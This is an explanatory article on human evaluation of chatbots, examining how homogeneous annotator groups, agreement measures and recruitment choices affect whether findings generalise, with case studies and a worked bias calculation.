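# Who judges the chatbot: homogeneous annotator groups, cultural control and generalisability in human evaluation

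## What human evaluation of a chatbot measures

In human evaluation of a chatbot, people read its responses or hold a conversation with it, and record a judgement. Researchers rely on human evaluation because automatically computed scores often differ from people's judgements of the same text. Developers use the results to decide whether a new version improves on the last, and buyers use them to choose between products. Companies also train the language models behind chatbots on the same kind of judgement.

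An annotator is a person who rates, labels or compares chatbot responses for a study, such as a student who scores each of forty conversations for politeness. The annotators in a study are often alike in country, first language, age or education. Whether their judgements hold for the people who will use the chatbot depends partly on what the researchers asked them to do.

### From single answers to a result

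The simplest task is rating conversations on a scale. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had annotators read whole conversations of about thirty messages between students and four chatbots, and rate each one from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, grammar and emotional understanding. Each chatbot's score was the average across its conversations. Averaging in this way assumes, without testing it, that one annotator's 4 is equivalent to another's.

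In a labelling task, the annotator decides whether a response has some property, such as being unsafe. Finch and colleagues used a similar label, "antisocial", for responses that are insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. Annotators marked each chatbot message yes or no, and the chatbot's score was the share of messages marked yes.

When several annotators label the same response, researchers commonly keep only the majority label. If two choose "unsafe" and one chooses "safe", the response is recorded as unsafe and the third label is discarded, as Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. This is sensible when the dissenting annotator has misread the response, but less sensible when no single right answer exists. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that majority voting then limits how far minority perspectives appear in the data.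 Suppose 30 per cent of users would find a response threatening. If annotators are drawn at random from all users, the majority label will be "safe" about 78 per cent of the time with three annotators and about 92 per cent of the time with eleven, so adding annotators makes the minority view harder to see.

The remaining task is pairwise comparison, in which the annotator sees two responses or two chatbots and picks the better one or declares a tie. One question in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before learning their names. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they thought a large crowd of strangers was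 unlikely to apply one grading standard.

Votes on pairs become a ranking through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot gets a strength, written ξ, and the model sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

Two chatbots of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a vote; if A leads by one unit, its chance is about 73 per cent. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and ranks the chatbots by them. Each chatbot has a single strength for all voters, so if English speakers favour A and Chinese speakers favour B, the formula still produces one ranking, which depends on the mix of voters. Chiang and colleagues reported that, by January 2024, 77 per cent of the Arena's conversations were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese.

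Scores and comparisons react differently when the annotators change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Besides picking a winner, Arena voters can choose "both are bad", which, like a score, judges whether the answers are good enough. For the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner.

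Direct comparisons between chatbots may still depend on the choice of annotator. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, varied the kind of annotator rather than the month. In their data, the differences between chatbots changed less on the 1-to-5 scales than in direct comparisons.

### Validity, generalisability and agreement

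A validation study tests whether a new chatbot, scale or metric does what its authors say, usually using human judgements. In 2022, for example, Finch and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no labels on single messages measure a chatbot more reliably than scores or comparisons do, and found that most of the labels did.

The target population is the people the researchers want to draw a conclusion about. For a chatbot that answers questions about pensions, that means people with pensions to ask about, regardless of who tested it.

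Internal validity is the degree to which a conclusion is correct for the people and conditions in the study. If annotators always read chatbot A's answer first, and people tend to favour whatever they read first, the conclusion that A is better may be wrong even for those annotators.

Generalisability, also called external validity, is the degree to which a conclusion holds for people or conditions outside the study. For example, undergraduates in Toronto may find a chatbot polite when pensioners in Toronto or undergraduates in Seoul do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state for which people, tasks and settings they expect a finding to hold, and lists convenience samples, meaning whoever is easiest to recruit, among the threats to generalisability. The guidelines are meant for experiments that give some participants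 access to AI and withhold it from others, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to ratings. Finch and colleagues, whose annotators were all professional crowdworkers from one company, wrote that it was unclear how far their results would carry over to other annotators.

Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. Two annotators who put the same safe-or-unsafe label on 91 of 100 responses agree 91 per cent of the time. That sounds better than it is. If each of them calls 90 per cent of responses safe, luck alone would produce a match on 82 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Researchers therefore usually correct for chance:

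(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups. On all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people record what 41 research papers disclosed about their annotators. They matched on 79.2 per cent of entries, but their alpha was 0.585.

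It is easy to mistake agreement among annotators for truth. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Its rules were strict enough to make the annotators agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Low agreement between annotator groups also needs careful interpretation. In a 2024 study, Finch and colleagues had students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers judge the same conversations, and agreement between any two groups rarely passed an alpha of 0.5. Much of this disagreement already existed within groups, so the groups' different backgrounds can't fully explain it. Two crowdworkers from the same pool, scoring the same conversation for overall quality, reached an alpha of only 0.29.

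### Sums and sympathy

Kraus and Kroll place annotation tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting the words in a document or checking a chatbot's claim that 17 × 24 is 408. An annotator who gets one of these wrong has made a mistake, wherever they are from. In the middle are tasks that written guidelines can define but that leave doubtful cases, such as saying what an ambiguous picture shows. At the other end are judgements that people can make only by drawing on their own background and beliefs, for example whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about these judgements may be what a researcher needs to record, rather than an error to remove.

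Even experts judging a single topic, such as empathy, agree much more on some qualities than on others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. The typical pair of experts reached a kappa of 0.77 on how much practical advice the helper offered, but only 0.29 on whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. Raters can find advice directly in the text, but judging whether a response communicates understanding depends partly on their own interpretation.

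Annotators can disagree about politeness because they follow different cultural norms. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, point out that a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, where many English speakers would find the imperative rude and expect a question. Two annotators could both understand such an offer, follow the same instructions and still score it differently, and more training would not show which of them was mistaken.

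Safety labels also leave room for interpretation, since annotators may disagree about how vulgar something must be to count as "excessively vulgar". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for a well-known collection of emotion labels and 0.46 for one of hate-speech labels. Vague instructions and tired annotators also lower agreement, so these figures don't prove that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Stronger evidence would be disagreement that correlates with differences in background.

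### Ten students

Suppose ten students at one university talk to chatbots A and B, and all ten say that A is warmer. If students there were equally likely to choose either chatbot, all ten would choose A only about once in a thousand tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the finding looks solid for students like these.

We can infer little about other users, because the once-in-a-thousand figure applies only to people who could have been in the sample, and a retired bus driver could not have been. The ten annotators may even agree because of something they have in common. Perhaps chatbot A jokes like a classmate, which the bus driver would find presumptuous.

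Other users could score the chatbots differently from the students but still rank them in the same order. In an example from Finch and colleagues, one group scores chatbot X at 3.0 and chatbot Y at 3.5, while another scores them 4.0 and 4.5. The groups disagree about every score but agree that Y is better by half a point. Other users could instead prefer B, and ten similar annotators cannot show which of these is the case. Using similar annotators lets a small study reach a clear answer, but that answer covers few people.

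Recruiting more annotators with similar backgrounds does not make the results a better guide to what other people think. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) had 428 annotators compare screens produced by language models. Their ages ranged from 18 to over 65, but all were native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used 16 annotators, all men from one country with university affiliations and some training in machine learning. The larger group gives a steadier estimate only of what American graduates think.

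### Traits, experience, and three things that are not the same

Researchers record demographic traits such as age, gender, education and country because they are quick to collect, but these traits are stand-ins for what a person has lived through. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested how good the stand-ins are, using posts that were arguably hateful rather than chatbot responses. The researchers recruited annotators with and without direct experience of the subject, such as migration or belonging to a minority religion. Those with experience found the posts more relevant to themselves but did not rate them detectably more harmful. Harm ratings were higher when annotators had a short guided conversation about their own lives before labelling (3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 without it). The researchers acknowledge that some annotators may have guessed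 what was wanted, and they had written the posts to divide readers, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that giving a statistical model the annotators' demographic traits did not significantly improve its predictions of how each would label toxic comments. Two groups can differ on average even when knowing which group a person belongs to does little to predict that person's labels.

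Country, culture and language are especially easy to confuse. Country can mean where a person lives or where they come from, and the two can differ. The 104 annotators whom Munir and colleagues recruited all lived in Canada or the United States but had been born in 23 countries. Language is what a person reads and writes. Culture is harder to define. Hershcovich and colleagues describe it roughly as a group's way of life, including the beliefs and knowledge through which its members interpret what they hear. They note that English speakers do not share a single set of values, while a fairly uniform Nordic culture spans several languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Borders are no better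 a guide to culture than language is, and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises one test set for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

Researchers mostly know that language and country are imperfect stand-ins for culture, but use them because they are observable. In the survey *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8 per cent of papers used language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2 per cent used geography. Of the 57 papers that *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) examined, about 37 per cent acknowledged that their own proxy was limited or too coarse. A chatbot evaluation with English-speaking annotators in India and the United States varies the country and keeps the language fixed, but how far it varies culture is unknown. Readers often cannot establish how well the annotators know the language either. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers from 2018 to 2025 reported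 annotators' language proficiency for only 24 per cent of 2,667 annotation tasks.

Recruiting only these ten students raises three questions. Why would researchers do it? How does the students' similarity affect the result, both for students and for everyone else? And how can researchers correct for it, either before the study, by giving every chatbot the same mix of annotators from each place, or afterwards, by reweighting the answers or asking different people?

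## Why early studies recruit one kind of annotator

Researchers recruit similar annotators partly because the task may require people who understand the users' culture, read their language well and apply a scale in the same way. There are also practical reasons: money is short, recruitment platforms make some people easier to find than others, and colleagues are nearby.

Researchers use deliberate control when they choose a trait in advance because the judgement depends on it, as when a study of Swedish conversations requires Swedish speakers. In convenience recruitment, they take whoever is available and explain the group's similarity afterwards, usually among the study's limitations. Both methods can produce identical groups, but only deliberate control requires researchers to connect the trait to the task.

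### Swedish annotators for Swedish conversations

The most detailed argument for deliberate control comes from Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*. They built a scale for judging, from video, how much people enjoy talking to a robot. The robot had an animated face and used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate its replies, so participants were in effect talking aloud to a chatbot. In the validation study, 25 older adults with an average age of about 75 each talked to the robot in Swedish for roughly seven minutes, producing 174 minutes of video.

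In a first trial, the robot had spoken English to six Swedish-speaking older adults, and the researchers concluded that people like them needed to talk in their native language.

Irfan and colleagues argue that annotators must know the users' culture thoroughly, because culture affects how people see robots and behave towards them. A native speaker will also understand idioms and proverbs more easily. They wanted annotators who knew the literature on enjoyment, understood older people's reactions and could align their perceptions with one another. Since few people have all these qualities, they chose three PhD researchers. One had studied user enjoyment, another had worked on robots for older adults, and the third specialised in the mix of speech, gesture and expression that people use with robots. All three were native Swedish speakers who knew Swedish culture well.

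The researchers deliberately held language and culture fixed and varied expertise, but they did not match the annotators' ages to the users'. The annotators were 30 on average, about 45 years younger than the users, and only one had a research background with older adults. If familiarity with the users matters as much as Irfan and colleagues say, this age gap may matter too.

The annotators began by rating three example videos alone, using a scale adapted from research on married couples. They then met for four hours and replayed every exchange until they agreed on a rating. From this they wrote a list of cues, such as playfulness and asking the robot questions (enjoyment) or sighing and a flat tone (the opposite), and settled on five levels:

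1. discomfort or frustration
2. boredom, or a breakdown in the interaction
3. politely keeping up the interaction
4. smooth and effortless interaction
5. immersion in the conversation, or a deeper connection with the robot

The third level makes the argument for cultural familiarity plausible, because someone who does not know how older Swedes make polite conversation could mistake their courtesy for pleasure or boredom.

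Next, each annotator independently rated the 590 exchanges in the other 25 videos. Irfan and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when differences between conversations are large compared with differences between annotators. For a single annotator it was 0.47, just inside the range they class as poor, and with so few users the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.23 to 0.69. For the average of all three annotators it was 0.72. The average does better because individual quirks partly cancel out, even though the annotators agree no more than before. A standard formula predicts almost the same figure from the single-annotator value alone:

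(3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73.

One annotator gave higher ratings on average than the other two (3.31 against 3.12 and 3.11). Leaving that person out raised the single-annotator figure from 0.47 to 0.74. But the researchers chose whom to leave out after seeing the ratings, so 0.74 is an optimistic estimate. The person they left out was also the specialist in user enjoyment, so the closer agreement between the remaining two does not prove that they were right.

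Annotators who shared a language and a culture still sometimes disagreed sharply about what a user's behaviour meant. When one user laughed, the generous annotator saw high enjoyment and gave a 5, while the others saw frustration and gave a 2 and a 3. Another user asked the robot to make more eye contact, and the ratings were 5, 1 and 2. The user could have been treating the robot as a person or complaining about it.

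The users had also filled in a questionnaire about how satisfying, fun, interesting and strange the conversation was. The annotators' overall scores correlated moderately with the average of these answers (0.36), but with 25 users that could be chance. The correlation with how interesting users found the conversation was 0.09. Only the correlation with the strangeness question was statistically significant (0.42, p = 0.04), which is weak evidence from one of five comparisons.

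User and annotator scores differed especially widely in two conversations. In one, the user said they had seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they thought so. The user tried twice to change the subject, fidgeted and looked to the experimenters for help. The annotators gave a low score, but the user gave high marks for everything, perhaps to please the researchers or because talking to a robot was new to them. In the other, the robot repeatedly failed to handle the user's practical requests. The user laughed off the failures, and the annotators scored the conversation higher than the user did.

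Irfan and colleagues take the second case as a reminder that annotators and users do not always assess the same thing. That is fair, and the UFO case suggests that a questionnaire is an imperfect standard too. But knowing the users' culture did not let the annotators reliably predict what the users would report. How much it helped is unknown, because no annotators from elsewhere rated the same videos.

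For studies in other cultures, Irfan and colleagues recommend keeping the five levels but agreeing on the cues again, since a gesture such as a thumbs-up means different things in different places. They suggest recruiting three annotators who know the local culture and setting, and having them rate three example videos and discuss the cues before rating the rest. They call the scale generalisable on this basis, though they tested it only in what they describe as a Nordic Western setting. If each country uses its own annotators and cues, however, a score of 4 in Sweden may not mean the same as a 4 in Japan.

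### Native English and where it comes from

Annotators must be able to read the conversation. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of research on software that writes creative text, found that papers without expert annotators mostly either ensured proficiency in the language or reported no special requirement. Proficiency is reasonable to control, but it does not explain why all the annotators should live in one country.

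In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used annotators both to train and to test Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. They recruited through an online platform and accepted only native English speakers who were based in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. Of these annotators, 81 per cent were white, 54 per cent were women and 34 per cent had a postgraduate degree. The white share is close to that of the British population, but the education requirement excluded most British adults.

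The screening was clearly deliberate, but Glaese and colleagues give no reason for these criteria where they set them out. The two measures they list for ensuring good ratings are a tutorial and comprehension checks, on which annotators had to score at least 75 per cent. Language could justify requiring good English, but not the residence rule. The degree requirement needs a separate argument, particularly as the annotators had to decide whether Sparrow had insulted someone or relied on a stereotype.

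Requiring native English speakers does not necessarily produce a Western group either. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) used annotators to check whether sources supported what language models wrote, including answers in conversations. The annotators were a single team in Hyderabad, native speakers of Indian English, who would have met Sparrow's language requirement but not its residence rule. The group was still homogeneous. After a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the researchers reported common errors back to the team and revised the instructions, which is easier with one standing team than with a changing group of annotators.

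Controlling annotators' language can also leave their culture uncontrolled. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) generated conversations between a chatbot and simulated users whose profiles came from an international survey of values. One simulated user is a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia who asks how to earn more. To check the conversations, the researchers recruited annotators through the platform Prolific and screened them for native English. These annotators can tell whether the English sounds natural, but it is harder for them to judge whether a Serbian clerk would ask those questions, because that takes the knowledge of the users' culture that Irfan and colleagues had insisted on.

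### Selecting people who agree

Researchers also choose similar annotators in the hope that they will agree, since agreement reduces noise and lets a small study detect a difference. Irfan and colleagues pursued agreement through discussion instead.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to handle social situations such as bargaining or persuading a friend to join a trip. Annotators scored the models' conversations on seven qualities, including how believable a character was and whether it achieved its goal. Only residents of the United Kingdom and the United States could take the qualifying test. Candidates scored a sample conversation, and the researchers compared their scores with the average from four annotators on their own team. Scores were supposed to fall within two points of that average, but so few candidates managed this that the researchers also admitted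 people whose written reasons made sense, and told them which instructions to reread. The final group was 30 annotators from Prolific and the four internal ones, most of them in the United States.

Two annotators scored each conversation. If they disagreed strongly, for example by more than five points on the ten-point scale for achieving a goal, the researchers discarded both answers and had others score the conversation again. They did this for about 20 per cent of the conversations. The author who did the filtering did not know which character the tested model had played, which guards against favouring one model but not against favouring one kind of annotator. Chance-corrected agreement on goals reached 0.60, but that figure presumably describes only the answers that were kept and so overstates how far the original annotators agreed. The annotators were also alike in how they judged, not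 just in country, because the qualifying test favoured people who judged as the internal team did.

Similar annotators do not always agree, even after careful screening. Glaese and colleagues called agreement in their study fairly low. Annotators chose the same best response from three options 67 per cent of the time, excluding ties, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.22, around chance level. This may be partly because some ratings clustered near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to agree about. Irfan and colleagues describe an earlier chatbot study in which two annotators still did not agree after a session to align their standards, even when the researchers reduced a seven-point scale to "low" and "high".

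These studies show that similarity among annotators does not guarantee high agreement, but they can't show whether it helps, because none had a mixed group rate the same items. High agreement may not be essential. Glaese and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT and an early assistant from Anthropic as evidence that combining the choices of annotators who often disagree can still yield meaningful preferences and improve a model.

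### Money, platforms and colleagues

A small budget better explains why a study has few annotators than why those annotators are similar. Wang and colleagues say they tested 14 of 90 social scenarios, with two pairs of characters in each, because their budget was limited. That gave people 28 conversations to judge for each of six models. They do not give budget as the reason for recruiting in two countries.

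However, adding countries brings extra work. Wang and colleagues paid $1.50 a task in the United States and added bonuses in the United Kingdom to meet the higher minimum wage there. Reporting results for each country also requires enough annotators in each, and a study in several languages needs translations.

Recruitment platforms influence who takes part because some traits are easy to screen for. The Sparrow, SOTOPIA-π and *Alignment by Stereotyping* teams all recruited online and filtered by country or first language. A platform can apply such a filter to thousands of people at once, but researchers would find it hard to screen for people who know how older Swedes behave when they are bored but polite. Researchers may therefore control the traits that the platform records, even if other traits matter more to the judgement.

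Colleagues are even easier to recruit. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) tests how well language models spot flaws in everyday conversations. For comparison, three people rated 100 conversations for fluency, coherence, common sense and overall quality. All three were members of the researchers' own lab, and two were co-authors of the paper. They had graduate-level expertise in computational linguistics, which is useful for finding contradictions. The paper acknowledges that a larger and more diverse group might have reduced bias, but says this was not considered because the study was small.

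The annotators shared a Western background, so the paper warns that its conclusions may not extend to other cultures, particularly those where people leave more unsaid. Its own instructions contain a small example of this cultural limitation. They illustrate a lapse of common sense with someone drinking coffee as a summer refreshment. This would puzzle an annotator from Greece or South Korea, where iced coffee is an ordinary summer drink, but the three annotators might never have noticed the problem. Their reported agreement, between 0.65 and 0.74 on the three qualities where they found any flaws, is somewhat inflated because it compares each person's ratings with an average that includes those same ratings.

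Recruiting colleagues was still common enough in 2025 that researchers could do it without comment. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025) had language models guess the missing half of a conversation and asked people whether the guess or the real reply fitted better. The 16 annotators were unpaid volunteers from the authors' institution and nearby. Nine were PhD students and 12 were men. The paper's long limitations section covers invented details, small models and privacy, but does not mention the annotators.

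| Study | Year | Annotators | Stated reason | Stated limit | Control or convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | 2022 | UK residents with English as first language, all with degrees; 81% white | None given with the criteria | Fairly low agreement | Deliberate, purpose unstated |
| Irfan and colleagues (HRI CUES) | 2024 | Three PhD researchers, native Swedish speakers | Must know users' culture and language | Cues may differ in other cultures | Deliberate control |
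| Wang and colleagues (SOTOPIA-π) | 2024 | 30 from Prolific and 4 internal, in the US and UK | None given for the countries; budget limited the conversations judged | Poor conversations are hard to score | Control of agreement; countries unexplained |
| Mendonça and colleagues | 2024 | Three members of the authors' lab, Western background | Small scale of the study | May not extend to non-Western cultures | Convenience explained afterwards |
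| Ebert and colleagues | 2025 | 16 volunteers from the authors' institution and nearby | None given | None about annotators | Convenience, unexplained |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2026 | Prolific annotators, native English | None given | Agreement too low to compare single conversations | Control of language only |

### How much papers disclose

These six studies at least describe their annotators. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers in computational linguistics report human evaluations of long texts written by language models. It found that 29 per cent of the papers gave no demographic information about annotators, 65 per cent did not name a recruitment platform and 23 per cent did not give the number of annotators. Of the papers that described their annotators, half used people they called domain experts, 31 per cent used students and 13 per cent used the papers' own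 authors.

None of the papers calculated in advance how many ratings were needed to detect a difference. This fits the idea that budgets and availability often decide a study's size, although researchers may also have followed the custom of their field. When a paper omits both who the annotators were and where they came from, readers cannot tell whether any similarity among them was deliberate.

The count also depends on what qualifies as disclosure. If 29 per cent of papers gave no demographic information, the other 71 per cent gave some, but possibly very little. The survey *Who Annotates in NLP?* used a stricter standard, counting a trait such as age, gender or education as reported only if the paper gave actual values with numbers. By that rule, a paper that described its annotators only as "a diverse group of adults" would have reported none of these traits.

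Even a fairly small study can report more about its annotators. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gender, age, education, language background and experience with language models of its 115 annotators. It describes them as a highly balanced mix of experts and general users, and readers can use the figures to judge the mix for themselves. Nearly 65 per cent had a university degree and 46 per cent were 45 or older, while only seven were between 35 and 44.

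## What a homogeneous group gains and loses

When similar annotators prefer one chatbot, whether other users would agree depends on one component of the ratings. Simple algebra separates this component from the others.

### What cancels and what remains

Suppose annotators score chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each score is a sum:

rating = average + system + group + system-by-group + annotator + item + noise

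The average covers all chatbots and all users. The other terms are departures from it:

- The system effect is how much better or worse this chatbot is than the average one, across all users.
- The group effect is how generously the annotator's group scores every chatbot.
- The system-by-group interaction is the extra liking or dislike that the group has for this chatbot in particular.
- The annotator effect is how generous this person is compared with the rest of the group.
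- The item effect is how easy the request was to answer well.
- Noise is everything else, including lapses of attention and personal tastes that the group does not share.

Imagine that half of all users belong to group 1 and half to group 2. If everyone scored chatbots A and B, the averages would be:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| Group 2 | 3.15 | 3.25 | −0.10 |
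| All users | 3.575 | 3.425 | 0.15 |

The overall average rating is 3.5. Group 1's average is 0.3 higher and group 2's is 0.3 lower, so the group effects are 0.3 and −0.3. A beats B by 0.15 across all users, so A's system effect is 0.075 and B's is −0.075. Adding the group 1 and A effects to the overall average gives 3.875, but group 1 gives A 4.00. The remaining 0.125 is the interaction between group 1 and A. For group 1 and B, the interaction is −0.125.

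Now let one annotator from group 1 score both chatbots' answers to the same request:

A = 3.5 + 0.075 + 0.3 + 0.125 + annotator + item + noise(A)

B = 3.5 − 0.075 + 0.3 − 0.125 + annotator + item + noise(B)

The average, the group effect, the annotator effect and the item effect are the same in both lines, so they disappear when we subtract one from the other:

A − B = 0.15 + 0.25 + noise(A) − noise(B)

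With enough annotators, the noise averages out to nearly zero. The 0.25 from the interaction does not, because every annotator in group 1 shares it. The study therefore finds a preference of 0.40, although the preference among all users is 0.15. In a pairwise comparison, annotators in effect do this subtraction in their heads, so their general generosity can't affect which chatbot wins, but the interaction still can.

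The group effect cancels only when chatbots are compared. A developer who wants to know how good A is on its own would get a score of 4.00 from group 1, but the score across all users is 3.575. A company that releases any chatbot scoring above 3.8 would release A if it relied on group 1's ratings, even though A's score across all users is too low.

The same group also has to judge both chatbots. If group 1 scored A and group 2 scored B, A would appear to win by 0.75 (4.00 − 3.25), five times the true margin, mostly because group 1 gives higher scores. If different members of group 1 scored each chatbot, the group effect would still cancel, but the annotator effects would not, and the study would need more people for the same precision.

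Crop scientists use the same algebra to compare treatments, such as wheat varieties, on several farms, with farms in place of annotator groups (Piepho, 2026, *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy*). Rich soil raises the yield of every variety, and this effect cancels out of the comparison as long as every variety grows on every farm. But some varieties do better on some farms than on others, and this doesn't cancel out. It is the main source of error when plots within a farm give similar results.

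### The bias of a one-group study

A study of group 1 estimates d1, that group's average preference for A over B. The developer usually wants the average preference in the target population, where each group g has a preference d_g and makes up a share w_g of the people. The bias is the difference between the two:

bias = d1 − Σ w_g d_g

The sum runs over every group, including group 1. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.15, so the bias is 0.25. With only two groups, the formula simplifies to

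bias = (1 − w1) × (d1 − d2).

The study is biased only if some of the target population is outside group 1 and those people have a different preference. If group 1 is the entire target population, the bias is zero, however unusual the group is. Talarico (2025), in *The merits of undergraduate student samples*, similarly argues that undergraduates are ideally representative for certain research questions in psychology. They would likewise be representative annotators for a chatbot that helps undergraduates choose their courses.

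Each group's share of users can determine which chatbot is preferred overall. If group 1 made up 90 per cent of users, the true preference for A would be 0.35 and the bias only 0.05. If it made up 10 per cent, the true preference would be −0.05, and the study would have picked the wrong chatbot. With these preferences, the preferred chatbot changes when group 1 falls below 20 per cent of users.

The formula does not include group effects, and two groups with the same average score may prefer different chatbots. Similar overall scores from a second group in a pilot study are therefore poor evidence that the group would rank the chatbots in the same order.

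Researchers cannot estimate the bias from group 1's ratings, because those ratings contain no information about d2. Reweighting can't help either when there are no ratings from group 2 to reweight. They need ratings from some people in group 2, or other grounds for thinking that the two groups' preferences are alike.

### A narrower interval around the wrong value

Suppose the differences annotators report between A and B have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 100 annotators, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√100 = 0.1, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

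If all 100 come from group 1, a typical interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.60 and misses the true value of 0.15. With 50 from each group, a typical interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.35. This interval contains the true value but also zero, so the researchers cannot tell which chatbot users prefer. The homogeneous study looks more successful because its interval excludes zero, but its estimate is more than twice the true margin.

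Recruiting more people from group 1 makes this worse:

| Annotators | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 from group 1 | 0.01 to 0.79 | 76% |
| 100 from group 1 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 29% |
| 400 from group 1 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 50 from each group | −0.05 to 0.35 | 95% |

All of these intervals are correct for the people the researchers sampled, but it is a mistake to read the first three as intervals for all users, because the usual formula assumes a random sample. The chapter *student samples in research* notes that confidence intervals are often biased without a simple random sample.

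A mixed study with 16 annotators, eight from each group, would on average come about as close to the true value as a study with an unlimited number of annotators from group 1 alone. The mixed study's standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25, which equals the bias of the group 1 study.

The homogeneous study also seems to need fewer people. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 per cent power. With a standard deviation of 1, the number of annotators required is roughly

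n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the size of the preference. A preference of 0.4 requires about 49 annotators and a preference of 0.15 about 350. It would be natural to credit the saving to the annotators' similarity, but it comes from group 1's stronger preference. A study of group 2 alone, which is just as homogeneous, would need nearly 800 people to detect a preference of 0.1.

In this example, similarity itself adds very little precision. Mixing the two groups raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.03, which increases the number of annotators needed for a given precision by about 6 per cent. Researchers can avoid this increase by averaging each group's ratings separately and then combining the averages.

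Similarity would further reduce the number of annotators needed if it also made individual tastes more alike. If the standard deviation within group 1 were 0.7 instead of 1, the study would need half as many annotators. Researchers hope for this reduction when they select people who agree.

Cost is a stronger reason to use a convenient group. *Broadening Convenience Samples to Advance Theoretical Progress and Avoid Bias* points out that cheaper samples allow faster and more precise research. If an annotator from group 1 costs $5 and one from group 2 costs $15, then $1,000 buys 200 people from group 1 or 50 from each. The 200 give a typical interval of 0.26 to 0.54, noticeably narrower than the mixed study's. The group 1 study is therefore the better use of the money if all of a developer's users are in group 1, but if they are evenly split, its more precise estimate describes only half of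 them.

### The dispute over narrow samples

Psychologists have argued about similar trade-offs for decades. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about human psychology from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Researchers often assumed, without saying so, either that populations differ little or that their usual participants are as representative as anyone else. Henrich and his colleagues reviewed comparisons from across the behavioural sciences and found that experimental results varied substantially between populations.

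Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, replied that many studies do not need diverse participants. Sherman was defending convenience samples, which need not be WEIRD. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, could use local students as a convenience sample.

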